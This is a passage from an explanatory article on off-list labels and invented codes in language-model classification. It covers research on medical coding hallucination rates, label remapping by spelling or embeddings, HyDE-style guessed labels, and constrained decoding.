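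If the shop left out the mapping and displayed the invented path, shoppers would see a department that doesn't exist. The reply would be right that something had gone wrong, but the model would still have done what the prompt asked. The mistake would be the shop's, for presenting a draft as a fact, and a more truthful model would not fix it. So an evaluator has to judge the model's output against the model's instructions, and the system's output against what its users will take it to mean. The evaluator should also check where else the raw labels go. If the shop stores them in a database, an analyst may later mistake them for real categories.

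The reply is stronger when the model was given the list. Someone who sees "shipping-issue" in a column headed "Topic" will reasonably believe it is one of the official topics, so the system has made a false claim even if the model only broke an instruction. With codes, the reply changes nothing, because a doctor who reads "SNOMED CT code" followed by a number will draw the same conclusion as someone who has read the prompt.

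### How researchers use the word

Researchers who classify text rarely draw these distinctions. In *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024) trained language models to rate film and product reviews with a single word, on a scale from "worse" to "excellent". They describe any answer outside the set of labels as "the notorious hallucination problem". By that definition, a model would be hallucinating if it called a glowing review "great", because "great" is not one of the labels.

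Civitarese, Fiori and colleagues (2024) use "hallucination" more broadly in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living*. Their system tells a language model what a home's sensors have registered, such as someone opening the fridge, and asks it to pick the most likely activity from a list. They write that a hallucination may lead to an activity outside the list or to a wrong prediction, and they compare the effect of a wrong prediction with that of a conventional classifier's mistakes.

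Civitarese and colleagues don't seem to call every off-list label a hallucination. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered "preparing late night snack" when the listed activity was "snacking", and their software matched the answer to the list. Even so, they report that their more advanced models never hallucinated an answer that broke the instructions. Presumably they didn't count this answer as a hallucination because it meant the right thing. An older and smaller model, Llama 2, gave answers such as "moving around the house", which did not resemble anything on the list.

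These two usages give very different hallucination rates. For eBay's largest model, Kasa and colleagues' usage would give a rate of 0.26%. Civitarese and colleagues' usage would also count every wrong topic that is on the list. There must be many of those, since the model's average F1 score across topics was 0.54, with labels from GPT-4o serving as the right answers. F1 combines precision (the share of the assigned labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the model assigned), and a perfect classifier scores 1.

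Other researchers use "hallucination" for failures to follow instructions. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, has a category called "instruction hallucination" for outputs that violate explicit constraints in the prompt. An off-list label would belong there if the prompt had said to choose from the list. *Hatevolution* (2025), a study of how models classify hate speech, counts any answer that doesn't follow the prompt's instruction as a hallucination, even if the model only repeats the instruction. One model, FLAN-Alpaca-large, hallucinated in this sense on a third of the test items. But a model that repeats its instructions hasn't given a label, so this usage has little to do with invention.

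*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) tests whether models can tell which of two sentences contains a hallucination. When a model answers with neither of the two labels nor a synonym of one, the paper calls the answer an "invalid output" rather than a hallucination. Some small models began to translate or paraphrase the sentence instead of answering, which also counted as invalid.

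In medical coding, *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) distinguishes two types of hallucination. A "Type I" hallucination is a code that does not exist, and a "Type II" hallucination is a real code for a condition the patient does not have. The "zero hallucination" in the paper's title refers only to Type I.

### Names and codes

An off-list name is often still useful because software can look for the listed name closest in meaning. Most codes, however, have no meaning of their own. In the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary for the signs and symptoms of disease, HP:0001250 stands for seizure and HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. These conditions are quite different even though their codes differ by only one digit, so if a model invents a code, there is no point in searching for the real one with the most similar digits.

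Genes allow a direct comparison between meaningful and arbitrary labels, because each gene has both. The gene named "tumor protein p53", for example, has the symbol TP53, which resembles its name, and the arbitrary number HGNC:11998. In *From memorization to generalization*, Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) gave GPT-4o gene names and asked for their symbols or numbers. The model got 98.7% of the symbols right, but only 8.5% of the numbers.

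They also tested whether embeddings connect names with codes, using the language model Llama 3.1. In slightly adapted notation, they calculated for each term $t_i$ and its code $c_i$

$$\Delta_i = \cos(\mathbf{e}_{t_i}, \mathbf{e}_{c_i}) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(\mathbf{e}_{t_i}, \mathbf{e}_{c_j}),$$

where $\mathbf{e}$ stands for an embedding, $n$ is the number of terms, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, a dot product that ignores the lengths of the two embeddings. The value of $\Delta_i$ shows how much closer a term is to its own code than to the codes of other terms. For gene symbols it was clearly above zero. For gene numbers, and for the codes of the two other vocabularies that they tested, it was about zero. The mapping that works for an invented furniture path would therefore work for gene symbols, but it would do no better than chance with codes.

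A model can only memorise codes one by one. Pericharla and colleagues trained a small version of Llama 3.1 on 600 terms from the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary for what genes do, together with their codes. Afterwards the model gave the right code for about 44% of those terms, up from 1%. On 600 other terms from the same vocabulary, it gained 1.2% of the codes and lost 1.3% that it had previously got right. We would expect this from Kalai and colleagues' analysis of arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

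Unlike an invented SNOMED CT code, an invented code in some other systems can carry partial meaning. In ICD-10-CM, the diagnosis codes that American hospitals use for billing, related conditions share their opening characters, and codes that begin with R stand for signs and symptoms. If a model added a non-existent ending to M51.27, the code for a displaced disc, a reader could still tell that the code referred to a disc problem. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) found that when models narrowly missed the right ICD-10-CM code, the mistake was mostly in the last one or two levels of the hierarchy. *Synthetic Hospital* scores diagnosis codes only on their first three characters, so a code with a wrong ending can still count as correct.

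An arbitrary code can also be real but have nothing to do with the text. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Rare Disease Concept Normalization* reports that ChatGPT got about 20% of Human Phenotype Ontology codes right in a September 2023 test. Asked for the code for "Vascular dilatation", it did not recognise the term and suggested "Arterial dilation", HP:0012824. The vocabulary has no entry called "Arterial dilation", and HP:0012824 is the code for "Severity". A program that only checked whether the code existed would have accepted it. The mismatch is visible only because ChatGPT also supplied a name, so it is a good idea to ask for both.

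### Invented codes in SNOMED CT

In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models invent SNOMED CT codes. They used 272 hospital discharge summaries and kept 68 for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had to attach codes to the medical phrases in these summaries. The reference for the 68 test summaries contains about 24,000 phrases with their correct codes. A code counted as hallucinated if it did not exist in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT.

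Each model worked in four set-ups:

- With given phrases, the model received the summary and a list of the phrases to code, and only had to supply the codes.
- In the end-to-end set-up, it had to find the phrases, state the position of each by counting characters, and supply the codes.
- With quoted phrases, it also had to find the phrases, but it could quote them instead of counting characters.
- With retrieval, it quoted the phrases without supplying codes. Software then used embeddings to find the five SNOMED CT entries with the most similar names, and the model picked one of them.

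The model therefore chose from a short list it could see in the retrieval set-up, whereas in the others the prompt named SNOMED CT without showing its contents.

For each model, the table gives the share of codes in its output that don't exist, first counting every use of a code and then counting each distinct code once.

| Set-up | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
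| Given phrases | 14.28% / 38.19% | 13.57% / 34.47% | 19.34% / 52.50% |
| End to end | 12.21% / 19.47% | 13.61% / 42.21% | 18.84% / 55.04% |
| Quoted phrases | 13.61% / 28.31% | 10.89% / 24.94% | 17.79% / 34.53% |
| Retrieval | 0.00% / 0.00% | 0.003% / 0.02% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The rates over distinct codes are higher because the models repeated real codes more often than invented ones. Suppose a model writes 100 codes, of which 85 are drawn from a set of 30 real codes and the other 15 are each a different invented code. Then 15% of all the codes are invented, but 33% of the distinct codes are (15 of 45). Born and colleagues use the distinct-code rates in their summary, which says that 20–55% of the generated codes were invalid. For a hospital that wants to know how many entries in its records would be wrong, the relevant rates are the lower ones, over all codes. These range from 11% to 19%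 without retrieval, which is still far too high for medical records.

The models invented codes most often for short abbreviations, many of them for blood tests. In the given-phrases set-up, all of the 100 phrases with the most invented codes had a real SNOMED CT code in the reference, so the models did not have to invent one. With quoted phrases, between 66% and 75% of them had a real code. The end-to-end prompt told the models to write nine zeros if they were uncertain, but they still invented 12% to 19% of their codes.

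Models invented codes for common conditions almost as often as for rare ones. The correlation between how often a concept occurs in discharge summaries and how often a model invented a code for it was only −0.04. Pericharla and colleagues found that models did better on widely used codes, but they counted how often the codes themselves appear in published papers. Doctors write "pneumonia" in their notes rather than its code, 233604007, so a common condition may still have a code that rarely appeared in a model's training data.

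The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit, calculated from the other digits, like the last digit of a bank card number. A code with the wrong check digit cannot exist in any edition. In most set-ups, more than 99% of the hallucinated codes had a wrong check digit, so a simple calculation would catch most of them without a copy of SNOMED CT. It would miss an invented number that happened to match a real entry. The hallucination rate also misses such cases, because it counts them as ordinary wrong codes.

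Retired codes are harder to judge. Without retrieval, 3.6% to 4.7% of the models' distinct codes were real ones that SNOMED CT has since withdrawn. Born and colleagues classify retired codes as hallucinations, but the rates in the table apparently leave them out. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a conventional coding tool they tested for comparison, returned 3.47% retired codes but had a hallucination rate of zero.

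The prompts asked only for SNOMED CT codes, without mentioning a date or a release. It is therefore debatable whether a model that gives a retired code has claimed that the code is current, although a hospital would certainly expect it to be. Codes from other editions raise the same problem. Without retrieval, all three models mixed in codes from local extensions of SNOMED CT, including one that belongs to Britain's National Health Service. Such a code satisfies the prompt but counts as hallucinated if the US release lacks it. This can't have affected the rates much, since the tables imply that at least 96% of the distinct hallucinated codes were malformed.

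### Fewer invented codes, but low accuracy

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, but most of the codes the models gave were wrong. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet invented one code each, for "leptomeningeal enhancement" and "foot drop", and GPT-5.2 invented none. The models' F1 scores were 19% to 23% with retrieval, compared with 44% to 61% when they quoted phrases and supplied codes from memory. Born and colleagues write that retrieval limits recall, but their table shows that precision fell even more, from about 70% to between 16% and 20%.

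Many were probably close, though. On a measure that gives partial credit for similar concepts, the retrieval set-up scored 41% to 45%, and the quoted-phrases set-up only 17% to 27%. A model that must choose among five candidates may often have to pick one that is slightly too broad or too narrow. A wrong code that exists may be closer to the truth than an invented one, but a hospital can't catch it with a check digit.

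A model that is shown candidate codes can still be accurate. *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025) tested 33 models on ICPC-2, a much smaller system of codes for primary care. Each model received results from a search engine and had to select the right code. Invented codes fell to nearly zero for most models, and 28 of the 33 reached an F1 above 0.8. Born and colleagues' models had to find every relevant phrase in a long hospital report as well as choose the codes. Search quality may also matter, because a model can't pick the right code if the search didn't find it.

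There are other reasons to treat Born and colleagues' accuracy scores with caution. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing medical coding product. They used an automated system to add and revise the test's correct answers, and their own product then scored an F1 of 90% on those answers. They acknowledge that this favours their product and makes the comparison with it unfair. The revised answers also affect the language models' F1 scores, because a model loses points if it divides a sentence into phrases differently from the revised answers. The hallucination rates are more trustworthy, since they depend only on whether a code is in the official release.

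Some figures in the text disagree with the tables. The highest rate over distinct codes is 52.50% in the text but 55.04% in the table. The conclusion says that roughly a third of the erroneous codes were malformed, while the tables imply that nearly all were. The tables are probably more reliable, because they agree with what the paper reports about check digits. Stronger models than these three have since appeared and may invent fewer codes.

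### A correct code from the wrong system

In the study, GPT-5.2 gave the code 787-2 for "MCV", which stands for mean corpuscular volume, the average size of a patient's red blood cells. The study counted this code as hallucinated because it does not exist in SNOMED CT. But 787-2 is a real code in LOINC, a separate system for laboratory tests and other measurements, where it stands for MCV as measured by an automated count.

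The phrase does refer to the size of red blood cells, and 787-2 is the code for measuring it. The only false claim is that 787-2 is a SNOMED CT code, and that claim comes entirely from the prompt. A laboratory specialist who saw "MCV: 787-2" without the prompt would recognise a LOINC code and find nothing wrong with it. This case is a problem for the view that we should judge an output without regard to the instructions, because that view would not count 787-2 as a hallucination but might count a shop category that a model invented on request.

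Even with the prompt, it is unclear whether the model hallucinated. It may have mistaken 787-2 for a SNOMED CT code, which would be a false belief. Or it may have recalled the right code for the test but ignored the request for SNOMED CT, which Liu and colleagues would call an instruction-following error. Born and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 as ignoring the prompt in these cases, which suggests an instruction-following error, yet they count the code as hallucinated. They also call the malformed codes fabrications that models are unlikely to have seen in training. That can hardly be true of LOINC codes, which presumably count as malformed because they don't follow SNOMED CT's format.

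Born and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's LOINC codes were wrong about as often as they were right. For the same abbreviation, the model also gave 33728-7, the LOINC code for the largest dimension of a tumour. Both codes come from the wrong system, but 33728-7 would be wrong even if LOINC were the right system.

Codes from the wrong system can outnumber invented ones. In *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering*, models had to find the codes for studies of how medicines affect large groups of patients. Of their 364 errors, 268 were omitted codes, 62 were codes from a different system than the reference used, and 5 were malformed or non-existent codes. Most of the 62 were well-formed codes from SNOMED CT or RxNorm, a system for medicines, while the reference used the numbering of OMOP, a common format for health data.

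It is better to look these codes up in the other common systems as well as in the reference, because an evaluator who checked only the reference could easily record all 67 as hallucinations. Software can file 787-2 under LOINC or translate it into its SNOMED CT equivalent, but it can't use a number that belongs to no system.

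## Matching labels to the list and checking the match

Software can match an off-list name such as "shipping-issue" to a listed one by comparing either spelling or meaning. *ArcheType* (Feuer, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested both on one task, labelling the columns of data tables. Its software gives a language model a list of allowed types and a few values from a column, such as "550mm, 608mm, 600mm", for which the right type is "number". If the model's answer is not on the list, a step called label remapping replaces it with a listed type.

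### Comparing the spelling

Exact matching accepts an answer only if it is identical to a listed entry. It never matches a sensible label to the wrong entry, but it rejects many good answers. In *Enhancing Local Life Service Recommendation with Agentic Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026), exact matching gave an accuracy of only about 0.39, because the model tended to describe businesses instead of naming their categories. It might write "a dessert shop specializing in Taiwanese taro balls and mango pomelo sago" when the listed category was "Hong Kong and Taiwanese Desserts".

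A looser method searches for a listed entry inside the answer, or for the answer inside a listed entry, and takes the longest match if there are several. This turns "The best option is number" into "number". But it ignores meaning, and short entries can match parts of unrelated words. The list of column types includes "age", so a plain text search would turn the answer "percentage" into "age".

Feuer and colleagues also wrote rules by hand for recurring mistakes. Some columns contained web addresses that stood for something else, such as whether an event takes place online, and the model could easily mistake them for ordinary addresses. A lookup table raised the accuracy for event attendance from 5% to 100%. On four test sets, such rules brought average gains of 1.3% to 9.9% and took at most two hours' work per set.

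The software can also run the model on the same question again, up to a fixed number of times, and accept the first answer that is on the list. Its settings make the output more varied with each attempt. This makes sense only if the model has seen the list. A model that has never seen Wayfair's category paths is unlikely to write one exactly, even after many attempts.

### Comparing the meaning

Nearest-embedding mapping, which Turnbull used for the coffee table, needs no shared words. Many systems score the match by cosine similarity instead of the plain dot product:

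$$\cos(\mathbf{a}, \mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_{c_i \in \mathcal{C}} \ \cos(\mathbf{e}_o, \mathbf{e}_{c_i})$$

Here $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert$ is the length of $\mathbf{a}$, and the other symbols are the same as in the coffee-table example. Dividing by the lengths stops an entry from scoring higher just because its embedding is long. Suppose the label is at (1, 0) and two entries are at (0.9, 0.1) and (2, 2). The dot products are 0.9 and 2, so the second entry scores higher, even though it points 45 degrees away from the label. The cosines are 0.99 and 0.71, so the first entry scores higher. If the encoder gives every embedding a length of 1, the dot product and the cosine are always equal.

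Feuer and colleagues compared the methods and found that all of them did better than no remapping. The best method combined searching the answer for a listed type with asking the model again. It beat embeddings whether the model saw three or ten values from each column.

That result may not carry over to labels that a model invents without seeing the list. The prompts in that test contained the list, so many off-list answers were probably listed types with a few extra words, which a text search can find. The invented coffee-table path neither contains a real path nor appears inside one, so a text search would find no match. The models in the test were also fairly old, and Feuer and colleagues found that small ones were especially prone to giving off-list answers.

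### Setting a minimum similarity

An obvious safeguard against poor matches is to accept the nearest entry only if its similarity reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{accept } \hat{y} \quad \text{only if} \quad \cos(\mathbf{e}_o, \mathbf{e}_{\hat{y}}) \geq \tau$$

Cory and Küpper (2026), in *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity*, use this rule in software that looks for personal data in the messages that apps send over the internet. If a label falls below the threshold, the software drops the annotation or asks the model again. They tell the model to copy labels exactly, so most deviations should be small, such as "Date of Birth" for "Date of birth". A high threshold works well for these.

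Free-form labels can differ much more from the entries they match. *Grading the Unannotated* (Veys, Gasco and Decorte, 2026) reports on a competition that used ESCO, the European Union's list of almost 14,000 job skills. One test set consists of alternative names that share few words with the official ones. The similarity between "extermination methods" and "pest management techniques" is 0.56, so a threshold of 0.6 would reject this correct match.

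On the same test set, mapping by meaning worked better than matching words. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, which rewards systems for putting the most relevant skills first, two standard word-matching methods got 0.26 and 0.27. Two small encoders trained for this kind of work got 0.63 and 0.66, and the best competitor got 0.85. The set slightly favours embeddings, because Veys and colleagues removed bad synonyms by dropping every pair with a similarity below 0.5, which was 20.7% of the candidates. In a check of 30 pairs, only about 10% were wrong, so the filter probably also removed some good but difficult pairs.

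### Asking a second model

Instead of trusting the nearest entry, the software can take the nearest ten or fifty and let a language model choose among them. The model can read the original input as well as the candidates, so it can notice distinctions that the embeddings miss. But it can only choose an entry that the search has found:

$$P(\text{right entry}) = P(\text{on the shortlist}) \times P(\text{chosen} \mid \text{on the shortlist})$$

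If the search finds the right entry 80% of the time and the model picks it in 90% of those cases, the system is right 72% of the time. A perfect model would raise this only to 80%.

In the ESCO competition, at least 27 of the 33 systems with adequate documentation searched first and then reranked the results with a second model. Scores depended heavily on the search method. One competitor added a 35-billion-parameter model to a simple word search and scored only 0.289, whereas an ordinary untuned combination of search and reranking scored 0.669.

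Many of the errors came from words that the sentence and the label had in common. One system ranked "operate cutting equipment" near the top for a sentence about a "cut-over", which is a switch to new software, and "computational fluid dynamics" for one about Microsoft Dynamics, a business program. The official names can mislead too. ESCO's "guide staff" looks like a good match for team leadership, but its description restricts it to informing staff about the rules for grants. Embedding each entry's description along with its name therefore helps, and 12 of the 13 competitors whose code Veys and colleagues read used descriptions in some way.

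A second model can also check a match after the software makes it. *Taxonomy-Aligned Risk Extraction from 10-K Filings with Autonomous Improvement Using LLMs* (Dolphin, Dursun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks that American companies describe in their annual reports into 140 categories. A language model that hasn't seen the categories writes a short tag for each risk and copies a supporting quotation from the report. Software then finds the category whose description is closest to the quotation, and another language model rates the match from 1 to 5.

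That second model rated 32% of the 16,615 matches "poor" or "very poor", and the system kept only the 64% rated 4 or 5. The ratings come from one model, and the researchers work for the company that sells the data, but so many rejections suggest that nearest-embedding mapping needs some check. Dolphin and colleagues write that similarity scores alone are not enough to find the bad matches. Repeated low ratings also helped them improve the list. For instance, if the explanations for low ratings repeatedly mention that a text is about European drug approval while the category description emphasises the American regulator, the description needs rewriting.

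The second model can reject every candidate. In *RAILS* (2026), a method for grouping documents, embeddings suggest existing labels, and the language model can choose one, write a new one, or mark the document as noise. It can write new labels because the set of labels can grow, which a shop's category list can't do in the middle of a search.

### Does the made-up label help?

All of these methods can also start from the input itself. Software could embed "brown coffee table" and look for the nearest category path without asking a language model to invent one. Turnbull had the model invent a path because queries and category paths use different language. An older search technique called HyDE ("hypothetical document embeddings") is based on the same reasoning.

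Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced HyDE for finding documents. A question doesn't look much like the passage that answers it, and an encoder usually needs many examples of questions with their answers before it can match the two. It is much easier to train an encoder to recognise that two passages are about the same thing. So HyDE asks a language model to write a passage that answers the question, and then searches for real passages that resemble the invented one. To make the search less dependent on a single invention, it can average the embeddings of $N$ invented passages and the question:

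$$\bar{\mathbf{e}} = \frac{\mathbf{e}_q + \mathbf{e}_{d_1} + \cdots + \mathbf{e}_{d_N}}{N+1}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_q$ is the embedding of the question, and $\mathbf{e}_{d_1}$ to $\mathbf{e}_{d_N}$ are those of the invented passages. Gao and colleagues expect these passages to contain mistakes, but they argue that an embedding is too small to hold every detail, so most of the invented details are lost and the subject remains. They call these details "hallucinated", although they asked the model to invent the passages.

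On a standard web search test, HyDE raised the score of an encoder that had not trained on search data from 44.5 to 61.3 out of 100. The benefit was less certain for an encoder that had trained on search data, which scored 62.1 alone, 60.2 with passages from the weakest language model, and 67.4 with passages from the strongest. Gao and colleagues recommend HyDE mainly for new search systems and expect a trained encoder to gradually replace it as user data accumulates.

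D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues applied the idea to labels in *In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification* (2024). In their program, Infer-Retrieve-Rank, a language model first guesses some labels (Infer). An encoder then finds the listed entries closest to the guesses (Retrieve), and a second language model reorders them (Rank). Three of their test sets, HOUSE, TECH and TECHWOLF, contain short passages from job advertisements, which the program had to label with the right ESCO skills. The fourth, BioDEX, contains medical papers labelled with drug side effects from a list of about 24,300 medical reactions.

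Their measure is rank-precision at 10, which looks at the first ten suggestions for each input:

$$\text{RP@}10 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\min(10, R_n)} \sum_{k=1}^{10} \text{Rel}(n,k)$$

$N$ is the number of inputs, $R_n$ is the number of correct labels for input $n$, and $\text{Rel}(n,k)$ is 1 if the $k$-th suggestion for that input is correct and 0 otherwise. Most of the job passages have only one or two correct skills, so the score is roughly the share of correct skills that appear among the first ten suggestions.

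The scores in the table are percentages. The last row comes from *Efficient Text Encoders for Labor Market Analysis* (Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues, 2025), which trained a small encoder to match sentences to ESCO skills without guessed labels.

| Method | HOUSE | TECH | TECHWOLF | BioDEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embed the input directly | 36.76 | 49.79 | 42.13 | 11.71 |
| Embed untuned guesses | 30.69 | 33.42 | 29.69 | 15.76 |
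| Embed tuned guesses | 52.62 | 62.45 | 56.50 | 24.77 |
| Tuned guesses, then reranking | 65.76 | 70.23 | 65.17 | 27.67 |
| Trained encoder without guesses (Decorte and colleagues) | 65.84 | 73.99 | 66.08 | not tested |

On the job passages, untuned guesses were worse than no guesses, but tuning reversed this. A stronger model wrote sample answers for ten passages, and the software tried different selections of them as examples in the guessing model's prompt. It kept the selection that gave the best results on about 50 labelled passages. The encoder stayed the same, so the 22-point gain on HOUSE came entirely from better guesses. Presumably the examples showed the model how ESCO's skill names usually look. Turnbull's six sample paths serve a similar purpose, so his method is probably closer to the tuned version.

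BioDEX seems to be an exception, since even the untuned guesses beat direct embedding. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest that a whole medical paper is hard to compress into one embedding, so it may help to have a model pick out the side effects first. But their program also favoured common labels on this set, by adjusting the similarity $s_i$ of each entry according to its frequency $p_i$:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i \cdot \log_{10}(1000\,p_i + 10)$$

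The similarity score doubles for an entry that applies to 9% of papers and stays roughly the same for a very rare one. The direct method apparently did not include this adjustment. Listing the most common side effects without reading the paper scored 21.51, more than either direct embedding or the untuned guesses, so the gain from guessing may come largely from favoring common entries.

The trained encoder's results are strong evidence against guessing labels for every input. The encoder did about as well on HOUSE as Infer-Retrieve-Rank, the full program with two language models, and slightly better on TECH and TECHWOLF. Decorte and colleagues also compared the two systems' speed and cost on 136 sentences, using April 2025 prices. Their encoder took 19 seconds and cost about $0.0005, while Infer-Retrieve-Rank took almost 15 minutes and cost $4.06.

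The encoder still learned from made-up text, since each of its 138,260 training pairs joined a skill to a synthetic job-advertisement sentence for that skill. This text was generated once, before training, and in the opposite direction, from the list to the input. A shop could do the same by having a model write likely search queries for each of its categories. This takes more work at the start, and some of that work has to be repeated whenever the list changes, whereas Turnbull's method only requires embedding the new entries.

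More recent evidence is mixed. *AstroGenesis* (2026), which describes a research assistant for astrophysics, compared HyDE with plain queries. HyDE's invented text made the ranking significantly worse when only one paper was right, possibly because it diluted the distinctive words in the query, but it brought more relevant papers onto the shortlist when there were several. The system now uses plain queries to search for passages. In the ESCO competition, the winner scored 0.85 and Decorte and colleagues' encoder scored 0.61, but the organisers did not compare guessed labels with direct embedding, so the gap doesn't show which method works better.

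Some of HyDE's success may also come from what the language model memorized in training. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) compares invented documents with the correct evidence to see how much of it the model had already learned. The same concern applies to Turnbull's demonstration. Wayfair's categories have been public since 2022, so some of them may have been in a model's training data, an advantage it would not have with a private list.

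So a made-up label is most useful when there is no trained encoder and the prompt can show what real labels look like. Direct embedding is very easy to try, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tuned their guesses with only fifty labelled inputs, so there is little reason not to compare the two.

### Keywords that the list lacks

Even a good label causes trouble if the list has no entry for it. The German National Library had this problem in a competition to assign subject terms to publications. *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (Kluge and Kähler, 2025) describes the library's system, which came fourth or first depending on the scoring. The list had 200,035 terms, far too many for a prompt, so each prompt contained eight to twelve sample texts with their correct terms, and the models wrote keywords freely.

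The library used 20 combinations of language model and prompt. Software mapped every keyword to the nearest subject term, added up the similarities for each term and divided by 20. This gave a score, $s_{\text{ens}}$, that was high if many combinations led to the same term. Another language model then rated how relevant each term was to the text, which gave a second score, $s_{\text{rel}}$, between 0 and 1. The final score was a weighted average:

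$$s_{\text{fin}} = 0.3\,s_{\text{ens}} + 0.7\,s_{\text{rel}}$$

Early results contained some strange terms because the mapping assigned sensible keywords to unrelated terms on the list. For example, the models had written the names of countries, but the list had no entries for countries. Kluge and Kähler tried setting a minimum similarity, but this was not enough to prevent the errors.

For example, suppose a book is about farming in Portugal, and the models label it "Portugal" and "farm income". "Portugal" isn't on the list, and the nearest term is "Port wine", with a similarity of 0.62. The nearest term to "farm income" is "Agricultural earnings", which is correct but has a similarity of only 0.60. Any threshold high enough to reject "Port wine" would also reject this correct match.

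Agreement between the models doesn't help either. If all 20 combinations produce "Portugal", the match is "Port wine", with an $s_{\text{ens}}$ of 0.62. If 12 of them produce "farm income", the correct term, "Agricultural earnings", gets only 0.36. The relevance rating can correct this, because the model that gives it has the text as input. With ratings of 0.1 for "Port wine" and 0.9 for "Agricultural earnings", the final scores are 0.26 and 0.74.

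To address this, Kluge and Kähler added 109,382 named entities, such as countries, that the library uses in its own catalogue, which brought the list to 309,417 entries. The software mapped each keyword to this larger list and then discarded every match that was not one of the original subject terms. "Portugal" now matches "Portugal" exactly, so the software discards it instead of mapping it to "Port wine". "Farm income" still maps to "Agricultural earnings". This works better than a threshold because the software compares the wrong term with a better alternative instead of a fixed number.

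Kluge and Kähler report fewer wrong terms as a result, though they don't say how many fewer. The remedy can also lose correct terms, because the software discards a keyword that should go to a listed term if it is closer to one of the additions. And it works only if someone has a larger list that covers what is missing. The library could draw on an authority file of over 1.3 million concepts, but a furniture shop would have to borrow a list from a shop with a wider range.

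### Whose mistake it is

If the catalogue files the farming book under "Port wine", readers will get false information about the book. The error arose in the mapping, which matched the language model's keyword "Portugal" to the wrong term. The keyword was true, and the prompt had asked for keywords, not for terms from the library's list. The false statement should be attributed to the system as a whole, or more precisely to the people who publish its output as a catalogue entry. Calling it a hallucination by the language model would lead engineers to work on the wrong component, since a better model would also write "Portugal".

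The opposite can happen too, when the model invents something and the mapping makes it look valid. Suppose a hospital's records mention a patient's cough and a clear chest X-ray, and a language model writes "pneumonia", which the patient doesn't have. Software looks up the term in SNOMED CT and attaches the correct code, 233604007. The label and the entry are very similar, so a similarity threshold can't catch the error. It measures how well the entry fits the label, not how well the label fits the patient. Only a comparison with the original text, such as the library's relevance rating, can reveal the invention. Dolphin and colleagues' supporting quotations allow another check, since software can easily test whether a quotation occurs in the document.

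Mapping also hides the false statement in output C, where the model had the whole list but wrote that its invented path was on it. If the software replaces this path with the real one without flagging the change, the shopper gets the right department, and nobody notices that the model isn't following its instructions.

Feuer and colleagues counted how often their software replaced an off-list answer. It replaced an average of 5.6% of answers on the test set with the highest accuracy (81.2%) and 29.5% on the one with the lowest (19.7%). In these figures, accuracy is lower where replacements are more frequent, although one passage in their paper states the reverse. An off-list answer may therefore be a sign that the input is difficult for the model.

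Feuer and colleagues argue that remapping can only improve the results, because an off-list answer would count as wrong anyway. That is true of an accuracy score, which treats missing and wrong labels alike. But for a user, a wrong label is often worse than a missing one, because a wrong entry from the official list is harder to notice. A system that maps labels should therefore store the model's original wording next to the final entry. Dolphin and colleagues do this and also keep the quotation and the rating, so anyone who doubts a category can see where it came from.

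## Restricting the model to the list, and inputs that fit no category

Mapping replaces an off-list label after the model has written it. Software can also prevent the model from writing one, which works well when the list contains a correct label. But a furniture shop's list has no correct label for a search such as "tomato soup", so a model restricted to that list must return a wrong one unless it is also allowed to abstain, either by giving no label or by answering "none of these".

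### Blocking tokens

Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding changes these probabilities. The software compares what the model has written so far with the list and blocks every token that cannot lead to a listed entry. If $A$ is the set of tokens that can, the new probabilities are

$$P'(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)}{\sum_{v \in A} P(v \mid y_{<t}, X)} & \text{if } y_t \in A \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

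Suppose the model has written "Furniture / Living Room" and would most likely continue with a slash, as it did in Turnbull's demonstration. If every listed path that starts this way continues with the word "Furniture", the software blocks the slash and the model has to write "Furniture". It then chooses among the listed categories at the next level and probably reaches the listed path for coffee tables.

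The software checks only that a token can lead to some entry on the list, even if that entry fits the input poorly. Suppose a shop's list has "Couches" and "Soap Dishes" but not "Sofas", and a shopper searches for a sofa. The model gives the token "So" a probability of 0.7 and "Cou" 0.3. The software allows "So" because "Soap Dishes" starts with it. The model would then continue with "fas" 99% of the time and "ap" 1%, but the software blocks "fas" and leaves only "ap". If the software always takes the most probable allowed token, the shopper gets soap dishes, even though the model gave "Soap Dishes" a probability of 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 and "Couches" 0.3.

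### Comparing the listed labels

Comparing whole labels avoids this trap. The software has the model calculate the probability of each listed label after the input, and returns the label with the highest. Kasa and colleagues used this method to stop their review-rating models from leaving the scale:

$$\hat{L} = \arg\max_{L_j \in \mathbf{L}} \ \log P(L_j \mid w_1, \ldots, w_n)$$

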